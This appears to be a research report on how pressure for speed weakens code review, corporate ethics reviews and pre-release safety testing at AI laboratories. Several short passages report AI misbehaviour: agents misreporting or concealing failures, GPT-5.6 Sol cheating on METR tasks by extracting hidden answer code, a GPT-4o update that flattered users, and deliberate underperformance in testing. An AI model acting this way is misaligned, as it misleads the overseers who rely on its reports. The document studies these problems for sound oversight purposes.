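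It is sensible to check less when an error would do little harm, but a short run of good results is a poor reason to stop checking, as it was for the insurer. Interviewees often realized they had checked too little only when something went visibly wrong. One said that receiving a citation to an article that did not exist "snapped me out of it".

Dissanayake and colleagues gave 36 people programming tasks to complete with an AI agent. The agent sometimes wrote correct code, sometimes code that failed visibly, and sometimes code with a hidden defect that still passed the available checks. Participants readily spotted the visible failures but often missed the hidden defects while remaining highly confident. Some ran tests that could not reveal the defect or misread evidence of it.

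A company therefore can't find out whether its review works by asking reviewers how sure they are. How active reviewers are is also a poor guide. Several of the people interviewed described long exchanges with an AI in which they approved each step, or asked for another attempt, without thinking about the content, yet a log would show them as closely involved. However, the study's participants worked alone on short tasks, so a team whose members know they will have to maintain the code may do better.

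AI can also move more of the burden onto review. In *From Preventive to Reactive*, Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 professional developers and watched them write security-related code with an AI assistant. None mentioned security in their first instructions to the assistant, even though some had just explained the relevant dangers in the interview. The developers used to think about security while writing code, but now tended to leave it until they reviewed the AI's code. Years of experience did not reliably predict who would do well.

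The study is small, and its developers used Gemini 2.5 Pro, which newer models had overtaken by late 2026. A newer assistant may handle more security problems without being told to. But if the habit is common, reviewers have to catch mistakes that the code's author would once have avoided. A company that also cuts back on review weakens the stage its engineers have come to rely on.

Some developers compensated by restricting what an agent could do, keeping standard instructions about security, or asking the AI after it finished whether any security problems remained. These methods helped, but no company rule required them, so a developer in a hurry could skip them.

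Long use of AI may also make people worse at checking it. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent produces plans, commands and results faster than anyone can read them, and keeps asking for permission to continue. Users get used to approving and stop paying attention, which is known as approval fatigue. As they do less of the work themselves, they also lose the skill and detailed knowledge they need to notice mistakes. One of the programmers Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed said "my coding skills are getting rusty".

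Mitchell and colleagues are arguing for a position, and much of their evidence about lost skills comes from other kinds of automation or from early studies. The fuller reviews at the firms Chen and Stratton studied show that fatigue doesn't always make review less thorough. Mitchell and colleagues propose remedies that include rotating reviewers, adding pauses before important approvals and giving people practice at the underlying task. These all take working time, so a company that cuts back on review to save time is unlikely to adopt them.

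### Whether an AI reviewer can replace a person

AI agents now take part in more than one in five code reviews on GitHub, the main website where programmers share and review code, according to GitHub figures cited in Osmani's *Agentic Code Review*. An AI reviewer can start at once, read every line and give the thousandth change as much attention as the first. It could be an improvement on a tired colleague who would have approved the change after a glance.

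The 84 percent coverage at He and colleagues' company measures how often the AI review tools ran, not how many faults they found, so it doesn't show how well they review. He and colleagues note that researchers are only beginning to evaluate such tools. To judge its AI reviewer, a company would need to know what share of serious faults it catches and whether those are the same faults that people catch.

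An AI reviewer may share the blind spots of the AI that wrote the code. In the LeadDev survey, 47 percent of respondents said their organizations relied on AI agents to review code that those same agents had written. Suppose an agent's code contains 100 faults, half of them slips and half from misunderstanding what the customer wanted. An AI reviewer with the same misunderstanding catches 70 percent of the slips and none of the rest, or 35 faults. A person who skims the code catches 30 percent of each kind, or 30 faults. If they work independently, the two together catch about 55, so a company that drops the person because the AI catches more lets about 20 more faults through.

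A different model might misunderstand different things, and a reviewer who can see the customer's original request might notice that the code doesn't do what the customer asked. Companies could measure the overlap for each pair of tools by planting known faults in code, as the insurer could in its letters. Few seem to have settled even basic rules, since only 14 percent of the LeadDev respondents said their organization had clear, consistently applied standards for reviewing AI-written code.

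People also learn the code by reviewing it, and they can't learn it in the same way when an AI does the review. In Chen and Stratton's data, people who already knew the code carried out 83 percent of reviews. If they stop reviewing, fewer people will know the code well enough to review it next year or repair it during an outage. This is a form of the capability trap, because the company saves hours now by using up knowledge it will need later.

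The evidence so far supports using AI as an additional reviewer, and as the only reviewer where mistakes do little harm and are easy to undo. Most of the firms in Chen and Stratton's study seem to use AI as an additional reviewer. Seventy-nine percent had adopted AI review tools, but people still did most of the reviewing. For code that handles payments or passwords, nobody has shown that AI review alone is enough. He and colleagues advise companies to decide in advance which changes may go through without human review, to keep track of the code that people no longer read, and to set targets for the coverage and depth of review alongside any target for output.

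### Code review at the AI laboratories

By 2026 AI was writing most of the new code at the leading AI laboratories, so the same arithmetic applies to them. O'Reilly reports that Anthropic studied its own staff in late 2025, surveying 132 engineers and conducting 53 interviews. Engineers used the company's model, Claude, in 60 percent of their daily work, and daily code changes per engineer had risen by 67 percent.

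Hiring more engineers would not relieve that pressure if they all wrote code at the new rate. When engineers review one another's work, if each writes 67 percent more changes, each also has 67 percent more to review. Someone who used to spend six hours a week on review would need ten to give each change the same attention. The 67 percent increase falls between the 36 percent at the firms Chen and Stratton studied, where review held up, and the tripling at the company where it didn't. Output figures alone can't show which of the two Anthropic resembled.

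A mistake that reviewers miss at an AI laboratory can do unusual damage, because some of the code runs other safeguards, including tests for dangerous abilities, runtime filters and systems that monitor agents at work. Unlike a billing error, which soon draws complaints, a mistake that makes a safety test too easy produces a good result, so nobody has a reason to look for it.

Laboratories are also likely to use their own models as reviewers, and a reviewing model may share the faults of the model that wrote the code, especially if both had similar training. Mitchell and colleagues add that agents sometimes give misleading accounts of their work or conceal failures. An engineer who reads the agent's summary instead of the code could unknowingly approve a harmful change.

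A laboratory could give outsiders a better idea of how it reviews code by publishing the same kinds of figures that He and colleagues took from one company's logs, reported separately for the code that runs its safeguards. The most useful would be the shares of changes that a person reviewed, that a person commented on, and that only an AI read before they took effect.

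## Ethics teams and launch reviews inside technology companies

Large technology companies hold launch reviews, in which people outside the product team look for possible harm before a new product or feature reaches customers. They do this because an engineer can approve working code without considering whether the finished product could hurt anyone. Some companies also employ AI ethics specialists, often called responsible-AI staff, who advise product teams during development.

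### Who submits, who decides and who pays

Under Meta's former launch review process, teams could not release a change to Instagram, WhatsApp or Facebook to billions of users until reviewers agreed. *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy* (Allyn and Bond, 2025), an NPR report based on internal documents and interviews, describes this process. Reviewers considered whether the change could violate users' privacy, harm minors or spread false or toxic content, and they did nearly all the work without automation.

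Specialist ethics teams often have little power over products. In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) interviewed 25 people, most of them current or former ethics workers at technology companies. These workers could test a model and recommend changes, but they usually could not require them. That authority lay with the product manager, who sets a product team's priorities and schedule. The product manager also controlled the money, so when a model's training data was flawed, ethics staff sometimes had to ask the product team to pay for new data or labels from its own budget.

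Suppose the insurer has a small ethics team, which discovers that the claims model ranks handwritten claims too low. Most of these come from older customers. Fixing the model would take a month and cost $100,000 in delayed savings and $40,000 for new data. The ethics team estimates a 10 percent chance that the flaw will lead to a $3 million lawsuit in two years. The expected loss is $300,000, so the insurer should delay the launch to fix the model. But the product manager reports results after six months and doesn't pay for lawsuits, so the fix looks like a $140,000 loss with no benefit. If the ethics team can only advise, the model launches with the flaw.

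A veto would prevent that mistake but could block a launch that should go ahead. If the expected loss were only $50,000, the insurer should launch at once, but a reviewer who would be blamed for a lawsuit and not for the delay has a reason to block the launch anyway. The insurer could instead let either side take the disagreement to an executive who is accountable for both the delay and any lawsuit. That works only if such an executive is willing to listen. A former ethics worker at a large technology company told Ali and colleagues that sometimes "no VP is willing to advocate for our team".

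Product teams can also avoid advice by never asking for it. A director told Ali and colleagues that there had been no need to consult the company's fairness team because each product team had its own standards. Academics had repeatedly criticized the director's part of the company for racial bias in its algorithms.

Product teams often consulted the ethics staff late, when a model was already trained and the launch date was close. Advice that might have changed the design a few months earlier could then only delay the launch, and the product teams resented it. The ethics staff reported much better experiences when teams consulted them at the design stage.

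### Working by persuasion

Many companies started without a specialist team. *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2020) draws on interviews in late 2019 with 26 people who worked on responsible AI at 19 organizations. Eleven did this work as volunteers on top of their official jobs, and 14 worked on it alone. In several cases, a company set up a full-time team only after volunteers had found possible bias in models about to be deployed. Employers most commonly judged these people on work that brought in revenue, so careful testing did little for their careers.

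Three years later, many of the people Ali and colleagues interviewed had official roles but still had to rely on persuasion. One avoided the words "fairness" and "ethics" and instead offered to help teams make a better product. This can work well when the harm also makes the product worse for its users, but it is less useful when the product succeeds because of the harmful feature.

The ethics staff also carried the burden of proof. A former intern at a company that made money from users' attention had to find evidence that the company would lose more by leaving a product alone than by slowing it down. The intern never saw strong enough evidence. Making the case required predicting future harm, and the company's data systems did little to support such research. The product team could launch without comparable proof that its product was safe.

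Influence built on personal relationships is also easy to lose. The same intern had three bosses in three months because the company kept reorganizing. When a sympathetic product manager moves to another team, an ethics worker has to start again with the next one, so a reorganization can weaken a safeguard even if nobody intended it to.

These interviews probably overrepresent frustration, because reviewers who get their way have less reason to talk to researchers about obstacles. But some of the worst experiences may also be missing. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people, and many declined because of non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers.

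Participants in a workshop that Rakova and colleagues held at a machine-learning conference recommended that people at many levels, from individual employees to the board, be able to veto an AI system. They thought it was most important that nobody could overrule a decision to stop. That would protect reviewers from a manager in a hurry, but it would also leave no way to reverse a mistaken veto.

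### How product managers see it

Smith, Luka and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 product managers and surveyed 303 people in product-management roles for *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*. Those interviewed saw themselves more as "guardrails", who uphold rules that senior managers have set, than as gatekeepers, who decide whether an ethical concern stops a launch. Engineers and ethics staff, by contrast, tend to think of product managers as gatekeepers. Some interviewees assumed that another department had already dealt with the risks. One said, "I guess I'm just trusting my colleagues". If engineers leave ethical decisions to product managers, who leave them to executives or to the ethics team, a product can launch without anyone having made them.

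Product managers also had a personal reason to hurry, because promotions depended on shipping products. The survey suggests which precautions survive under these conditions:

| Precaution | Share of respondents who took it |
|---|---|
| Protecting data privacy | 46.9% |
| Asking about the data or model to learn its limits | 38.3% |
| Testing for fairness or bias | 30.0% |
| Auditing generative AI tools | 25.4% |
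| Adversarial testing (trying to make the system misbehave) | 14.2% |
| None | 19.8% |

One person can take the first two precautions without delaying a launch. The last three usually need other people, special tools and a manager's approval. The pattern fits the prediction that resource-intensive checks that a launch must wait for are most at risk, although many respondents may never have had those checks. Privacy may also rank first because companies have had to obey privacy laws for years.

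Company policy seems to matter a great deal. Respondents whose employer had a policy on generative AI had 14 times the odds of doing adversarial testing. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so this doesn't mean that testing was 14 times as common. If 5 percent of respondents without a policy did the testing, for example, just over 40 percent of those with one would. The policy may not be the cause, because companies that take AI risks seriously are more likely both to write policies and to test.

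The answers are self-reported, and only about half of respondents described their role as product manager. Google funded the study. The finding that product managers need more support from above is convenient for people who might otherwise take the blame, but it doesn't flatter the executives who would have to provide it.

### What 161 studies found

Interviews at a few companies can't show whether these problems are common. Deng, Balayn and colleagues therefore reviewed 161 studies of people who build AI in industry in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026). They started from 45 papers they already knew, searched academic databases, and followed citations until they found no more relevant papers. They included only peer-reviewed studies published up to August 2025 that gathered evidence from practitioners, and sorted the findings into themes.

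More than 120 of the papers reported that companies gave responsible-AI work lower priority than other AI development. The complaint appears in the earliest papers, from 2019, and in papers from 2025. Responsible-AI staff often had to fit their tests into schedules and budgets that the developers had set. Senior managers frequently resisted their work when it would cost money or delay a launch.

Short timelines made ethics work shallower. In studies from 2024 and 2025, practitioners said they could do only surface-level tests for bias, although they knew how to do deeper ones. Documents meant to make developers think about risks became forms to fill in.

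Time pressure can also lead to staff shortages. Practitioners in some studies said colleagues had chosen other work because responsible AI had too few resources. Those who stayed had to cover for them, and many burned out. This resembles the capability trap, because each rushed project leaves fewer experienced people for the next one.

The figure of 120 counts papers, not companies, so it doesn't mean that three-quarters of companies neglect this work. Several papers may describe the same large employers. The evidence is mostly testimony, since 106 of the papers used interviews and only two used controlled experiments. But so many groups of researchers reported the same complaint over six years that it is unlikely to reflect only a few unhappy teams.

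### More staff, checklists and targets

The same review found that responsible-AI work had become more professional. Studies from before 2023 mostly described volunteers and improvised tests, while later ones describe dedicated engineers, designers, ethics specialists and policy analysts. Some companies turned voluntary guidelines into mandatory checklists and internal audits, or required products to meet set risk thresholds before release. Developers at some companies routinely tested for fairness and began thinking about it while still defining the problem.

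In one study, researchers interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023, and the practitioners reported that people in general had come to take AI ethics more seriously. Interviewing the same people twice gives better evidence of change than comparing different groups, which might have disagreed from the start.

Some practitioners' performance targets also came to include good documentation. This partly solves the multitask problem, because careful work that once earned nothing now counts toward a bonus or promotion. The benefit depends on what the target measures. Counting completed reports could encourage the box-ticking that practitioners complain about. Counting problems found and fixed would reward closer attention, although staff could still meet the target by reporting trivial ones.

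A company can employ professional ethics reviewers and still give their work low priority. Suppose it has two reviewers and launches 10 AI products a year, and some years later has six reviewers and launches 60. The team has tripled, but each product gets half as much reviewer time.

Most of the studies concern older kinds of AI, such as models that score loan applications, and all appeared before the demand for returns reached its 2026 level. They are good evidence that companies built up these safeguards before then, but they can't show whether companies kept them afterward.

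### Oversight that exists and oversight that decides

A company can have all the roles and checklists that Deng and colleagues describe and still launch whatever it had planned. Frimpong (2026), in *Ethics Suppression in AI Development*, calls this "ethics suppression", where a company keeps its formal oversight but gives it little effect on decisions. This differs from "ethics washing", or adopting ethical language mainly to look good to outsiders. For example, a company could set up an ethics team in good faith and later let its influence fade.

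Frimpong compares Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft and suggests several ways this can happen. A team may lose the ability to raise concerns with someone who can act on them. Shorter development cycles may leave too little time for proper discussion. Executives may care more about speed. When several departments share responsibility, each may leave the problem to the others. In all these cases, the company can keep publishing its principles.

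The comparison rests on company documents, public statements and published reports. Documents show which teams a company has, but rarely how often a team changed a decision. News reports cover disputes far more than problems that reviewers fixed quietly. The distinction is still useful because it suggests what a company would have to disclose: how many products its reviewers had delayed, changed or stopped, and how often an executive overruled them. A low number of blocked launches would be hard to interpret, since product teams might be fixing problems early or might have learned which questions not to ask.

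### Microsoft's ethics and society team

Microsoft's ethics and society team had about 30 members at its largest in 2020, including engineers, designers and philosophers. In October 2022 a reorganization cut it to about seven. On March 6, 2023, Microsoft told the remaining members that it was eliminating the team, as part of layoffs of 10,000 employees across the company. These details come from Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams*, which draws on interviews with current and former employees and a recording of a staff meeting.

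The team's job was to turn Microsoft's general AI principles into rules that designers could use. In 2022 it examined Bing Image Creator, which makes pictures from written descriptions. It found that a user could closely imitate an artist's work by typing the artist's name and a medium such as painting. The team suggested blocking the names of living artists or creating a marketplace for their work. Employees told Platformer that Microsoft did neither before launching the tool in several countries. Microsoft said it had modified the tool before launch to address the team's concerns. Both accounts could be true, and both are consistent with the team having the power to recommend changes but not to require them.

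In the recorded meeting after the October cut, John Montgomery, a vice president for AI, said the chief executive and the chief technology officer wanted to get OpenAI's latest models to customers quickly. He said the pressure was "very very high" and that, because of it, much of the team would move to other parts of the company. An employee asked him to reconsider, and he refused.

Speed probably mattered more than the cost of the team. Microsoft had told investors that each percentage point of the search market it took from Google would be worth $2 billion a year, or about $38 million a week. The salaries of a few dozen people are small by comparison. Competition with Google seems to be why a specialist team lost most of its members, which complicates the idea that rivalry mainly shortens tests while pressure for returns removes teams. But the final dismissals came during company-wide layoffs,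 so the two pressures are hard to separate.

Microsoft replied that its overall investment in responsible AI was growing. It still had an Office of Responsible AI, which wrote its rules. The company said that over six years it had increased the number of people in that office and in product teams who were accountable for applying its principles. Meyer (2023) also reported in *Microsoft’s A.I. ethics layoffs send a worrying signal* that the company praised the team's "trailblazing work".

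Montgomery described the change as putting more of the work inside product teams. Researchers often recommend this because specialists who join a project early can influence its design. But a specialist inside a product team may report to the manager whose launch their advice would delay. Microsoft lost a central team and the people dismissed in March. How much influence its ethics specialists lost depends on whether those who had moved in October kept working on ethics and whether anyone had to listen to them.

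Microsoft still employed responsible-AI researchers in 2026, including five of the nine people who wrote the review of 161 studies. Their research doesn't show who, if anyone, had taken over the old team's work with designers.

### Google's fast track

Google declared a "code red" in response to ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. The following January, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) described pressure inside Google and Meta to move faster, based on interviews with six current and former employees. It also cited a New York Times report that Google had proposed a "green lane" to shorten its process for assessing and reducing possible harms. According to the Times, which had seen a company presentation, Google also planned to let AI developers do some of their own reviews and to "recalibrate" how much risk it would accept.

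These are three different changes. The green lane reduced the time for review. Letting developers review their own work would take authority away from the specialists. Accepting more risk would lower the standard, so reviewers would approve products they had once rejected, even with the same time and authority as before.

A company can speed up a review without weakening it by shortening the wait for a reviewer. If a product waits five weeks and is then reviewed for one, moving it to the front of the queue cuts the total from six weeks to one. The reviewer still has a full week, although other products have to wait longer. If the company instead cuts the week of review to a day, it loses most of the check. The reports don't give the length of Google's reviews before and after the change, so they don't show whether Google shortened the wait or the review itself.

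Fortune (2023) reported that a Google spokesperson, asked about plans for a public chatbot, said the company continued to test its AI internally to make sure it was "helpful and safe". The statement didn't mention the green lane, Google's fast track for reviews. Reports from early 2023 can't show whether the fast track was an emergency measure or still shaped Google's reviews in 2026.

### Meta's automated risk reviews

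Meta went further by changing who decides. According to Allyn and Bond, it planned in 2025 to automate up to 90 percent of its product risk assessments. A product team now fills in a questionnaire and in most cases gets an "instant decision" from an AI system, which lists the risks and what the team must do about them. The team itself then confirms that it has met the requirements. Human review, previously the default, now takes place only in some cases, such as when a project involves new risks or when the team asks for it.

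Meta's reviewers could previously hold back a change until they were satisfied. Under the new process, most changes never reach them, so they have lost both scope and authority. Instant decisions also leave no time for discussion between people who might notice different dangers.

Meta replied that it was automating only "low-risk decisions", that people would still handle new and complex issues, and that it was auditing the automated decisions. Internal documents showed that the company was also considering automating reviews of AI safety, risks to young people, and violent or false content. Katie Harbath, who spent a decade working on public policy at Facebook, said automation could reduce duplicated work but needed human checks.

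If a product team doesn't foresee a danger, its answers to the questionnaire may not reveal it. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, said that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and that the company doesn't evaluate them mainly on privacy. Meta evaluated product teams partly on how quickly they launched. Krieger also said that some earlier self-assessments had become box-ticking exercises that missed significant risks.

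Large enough audits could show whether the system works. Auditors would need to check about 300 randomly chosen decisions and find no serious mistakes to be 95 percent confident that fewer than one in 100 was seriously wrong. They would also have to investigate each project themselves, because if they only reread the questionnaire, they would miss the same dangers.

Meta then laid off more than 100 employees from its privacy and risk teams in October 2025, according to Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams*. Michel Protti, its chief privacy and compliance officer for products, wrote in a memo that more consistent, automated reviews meant that "we don't need as many roles". Shibu (2025), in *Meta Lays Off Risk Employees As Technology Takes Over Jobs*, reported the same reason but gave no number. If the remaining staff also have to audit the automated system, the cuts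 could weaken the safeguard Meta had cited in its defense.

Meta has since published figures on automating a related process, code review. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Nagappan, 2026) describes a system that estimates the risk of each code change and approves the safer ones without waiting for a person. The system had reviewed more than 535,000 changes and approved more than 331,000. Engineers undid the changes it reviewed a third as often as other changes, and the changes it reviewed caused production incidents at one-fiftieth the rate.

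Those results are encouraging but hard to interpret. The system handles changes that already look safe, which should cause fewer problems even if its review adds nothing. Meta could find out by sending a random sample of the same low-risk changes to human reviewers and comparing the results.

The code system also shows how easily a company can loosen an automated gate. Meta raised the limit on acceptable risk from the 25th to the 50th percentile of its risk score, and the share of changes the system approved rose to 60 percent. The decision may have been sensible, and Meta measured some of its effects. But a company could loosen its product risk reviews the same way, by changing one number, without dismissing anyone or reorganizing a team.

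When a launch review misses a danger, Meta depends more on its content moderators, who remove harmful posts after users have published them. Meta was automating that work too. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, November 2026) summarized interviews in which employees told the Guardian that some moderation teams had shrunk to half or two-thirds of their former size. They said AI systems often misunderstood posts, especially in languages other than English, and removed some that should have stayed up. Meta replied that in its latest tests the AI made 13 percent fewer mistakes than people when acting against prohibited content and found 10 percent more real violations. Both accounts could be accurate, because results can improve on average while getting worse in particular languages.

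## Time for safety testing and reports before a model is released

Engineers at an AI laboratory can't tell from a new model's code what it will be able to do, so they have to test it, whereas engineers at a company like Meta usually understand the feature under launch review. Since 2024, laboratory staff and outside evaluators have complained that they get too little time to test models before launch.

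### From a finished model to a launch

The work has roughly six steps, though laboratories often overlap them and start on unfinished versions of the model, called checkpoints.

1. Staff measure dangerous abilities, such as helping someone to make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. They often use a "helpful-only" version that answers any request, because a model that refuses may hide what it knows.
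2. Experts try to provoke harmful behavior, which is called red teaming. For its model GPT-4o, OpenAI used more than 100 outside testers who between them spoke 45 languages, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card*.
3. Outside organizations run tests of their own. As OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains, some of them also get to read the model's reasoning, which can reveal that it is underperforming on purpose.
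4. Developers fix what the testers found, by training the model further or changing its filters.
5. Testers try again, to see whether the fixes work.
6. The laboratory decides whether to launch, and publishes the system card.

### Why testing gets squeezed

Suppose a laboratory allows 36 weeks to train a model and four to test it, and tells its customers the launch date. If training takes three weeks longer than planned, an overrun of only 8 percent, and the launch date doesn't change, testing loses three of its four weeks.

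Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that evaluators with more time can design tests for the particular model, debug them and run them again. Shortening the evaluation period can cut testing time by a larger percentage than the period itself, because setup still takes the same number of days. If setup takes four working days, a tester with 20 days has 16 left for testing, and a tester with five days has one. In that case, cutting the period by three-quarters cuts testing time by 94 percent.

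Safety testing rarely stops a launch, so an executive who has seen ten models pass may come to regard it as a formality. Ten passes are little evidence that testing is unnecessary. A model can also pass and still behave badly after release, like the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025 because it flattered users.

### One week for GPT-4o

The Washington Post published the first detailed account of rushed safety testing in July 2024, in a story that the Sun Journal also carried. GPT-4o was OpenAI's first big chance to apply its recently adopted frontier safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. Three people familiar with the matter said that members of the safety team had felt pressure to hurry the tests to meet a May launch date set by the company's leaders. The testers fitted the evaluations into a single week, and OpenAI had already invited employees to a launch party. One of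 the three people said, "We basically failed at the process."

A member of OpenAI's preparedness team, also speaking anonymously, confirmed that the evaluations took one week and that the timing had been "squeezed", but said a week was enough to complete them. The team had held dry runs and had human evaluators standing by in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. It had also agreed with the company's leaders that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested.

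The fallback was a good idea because it let OpenAI act on a bad result without missing its release date. It did less for the advisers who had to interpret the results. The team had warned them that they would have little time. OpenAI said it "didn't cut corners" but promised to allow more time in future. Both sides agree on the single week, so the story doesn't depend on trusting anonymous critics, but they disagree about whether a week was enough.

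The week was also only part of the testing. OpenAI's red teamers worked with versions of GPT-4o from early March until late June, starting about ten weeks before the launch on May 13 and continuing for six weeks after it. The model could accurately be described as tested for a week or for more than two months, depending on which testing is counted. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) is dated August 8, so the public used GPT-4o for 87 days before the full report came out.

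### Days instead of months

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given staff and outside groups just days to evaluate its latest models. The newspaper cited eight people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). GPT-4 was tested for six months before its release in 2023, while testers had days to evaluate the new o3 model, according to The Decoder's summary, *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*.

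Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)* quotes one person who had worked on testing o3 as saying that "because there is more demand for it, they want it out faster." It also reports that testers of GPT-4 discovered some of its dangerous capabilities only two months into their work. If that is right, a test lasting a few days could have missed them. Testers of later models had the advantage of knowing what GPT-4's testers had found, but a new model may also have dangers that nobody has seen before.

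The contrast between six months and a few days is probably overstated. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* points out that OpenAI began recruiting outside experts about seven months before it launched GPT-4 but didn't state how long they had access to the model. Some o3 testers had more than a few days. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, worked on o3 and its smaller relative o4-mini for 15 days according to OpenAI, or three weeks according to METR.

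### What automation can speed up

OpenAI replied that it had automated some of its tests and so needed less time for them. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

Automation can fit a lot of testing into a few days. For a later family of models, OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, which are methods of getting past a model's safeguards that work on many kinds of request (OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026)). A GPU is the kind of chip that runs AI models, and 10,000 of them could do that much work in about three days.

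Automated tests are also better than people at measuring how often a rare problem occurs. If 100 people each hold 50 ordinary conversations a day with a model for five days and see nothing wrong in those 25,000 conversations, they can conclude only that the problem probably occurs in fewer than one conversation in 8,300. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI took past conversations with the previous model and had Sol write the last reply in each. It estimated that about 8.6 replies in 100,000 would break its rules on harassment, a rate too low to measure with a week of human conversations. When OpenAI checked this method against real use of the older model, the estimates were typically off by a factor of about 1.2.

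The people who spoke to the Financial Times complained about missing tests as well as the number of days. OpenAI had promised to fine-tune models (train them further on specialized material) to see whether someone could adapt them to help make biological weapons. According to the newspaper, it had done this only with older, less capable models. Faster testing doesn't address that complaint. OpenAI said that no standard required fine-tuning and that it documented its methods openly.

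The third complaint was that OpenAI tested checkpoints and then released a version it had developed further. OpenAI said the tested and released versions were nearly identical. A laboratory can reduce the risk of missing a dangerous difference by repeating its quickest tests on the final version, and automation helps with this.

OpenAI's reply is therefore convincing about the amount of testing but much less convincing about the kinds of tests. Outsiders could not check what it said about the versions tested. No laboratory publishes a consistent record of how many hours it spent testing each model, which tests it used and which version it tested. Without such a record from OpenAI, nobody outside the company can say whether its testing as a whole shrank between GPT-4 and o3.

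### Late and missing reports

A laboratory in a hurry can also launch a model first and write up the tests later. In 2025 Google published its safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after people started using the model, and explained that the version in use was experimental. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report (EA Crux Project's *Lab Behavior & Industry*) and said that it was not one of the most advanced, or "frontier", models.

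Both explanations have some merit. A minor model may not justify a long report, and findings about an early version may soon be out of date. But an experimental model can do as much harm as a finished one if as many people use it, and in both cases the company chose the label that excused it. A late report is also less useful, because customers have already decided whether to rely on the model and an outside expert who notices a missing test can no longer ask for it before the launch.

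The two cases were part of a wider decline. In Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), researchers who score the largest developers on disclosure found that transparency had fallen since 2024. A study of 30 AI agents found that developers shared a lot about what their agents could do but withheld evidence about safety (University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*).

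### How long outside evaluators get

Outside evaluators publish some of the best evidence about testing time, because they and the laboratories often state when an evaluation began and ended. The table uses figures that miclchen collected from system cards and evaluators' reports. An AI model did the research, and a person checked some of the entries.

| Model | Released | Outside evaluator | Time |
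|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | About a week |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days or three weeks |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
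| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

METR's time with OpenAI's models rose from six days in 2024 to three weeks for GPT-5, then fell to two weeks, so these figures don't show a steady decline. Anthropic, which has a stronger reputation for caution than OpenAI, gave the shortest time in the table. But the table mixes evaluators who do different work, and it leaves out every model whose developer didn't disclose the time.

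Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because it decided that developing the experiments it needed would take too long. It had received its first checkpoint 12 days before the launch and a second two days later. Anthropic reported this in its system card and launched the model on schedule. Anthropic's outside evaluators could not hold up the release if they ran out of time.

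Some laboratories report giving outside evaluators more time. Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) compares the longest continuous access each company gave any outside evaluator. OpenAI reported two to three weeks for GPT-5, Google DeepMind three to five for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and xAI more than five for Grok 4. Google and xAI didn't name their evaluators, so outsiders can't ask them whether the time was enough. The comparison found no mention of outside testing for the models it examined from Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba.

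### What evaluators could establish in 2026

An evaluator may also have enough time for the first test but none for a retest. In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found a universal jailbreak in GPT-5.5 after six hours of expert work. OpenAI changed its safeguards and said its own outside testers had confirmed that the final version blocked all the verified high-severity jailbreaks for cyberattacks. But Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the institute couldn't properly test that version. The retest is the easiest step to run out of time for, because it can't begin until evaluators have found a problem and the developer has fixed it.

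More time would not solve every difficulty in testing. METR (2026) tried to estimate the length of software task that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time, measured by how long the task would take a person. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way, for example by extracting hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success, and METR considered neither figure robust. METR still concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other models, but it relied partly on test scores that OpenAI had shared.

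METR also warned readers not to treat its evaluation as formal oversight. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report, and OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on confidential information. METR says it changed none of its conclusions because of that review. It takes no payment for such work, although OpenAI offers to pay its outside assessors regardless of their findings.

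By the autumn, evaluators were asking to start testing much earlier. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version shortly before release is too late, because laboratories use new models internally long before the public does, and a model could do serious damage in that time. The risk also depends on how well the company watches its models, which evaluators can't judge by testing the model alone. Apollo wants evaluators to work inside the laboratories with the same access as employees.

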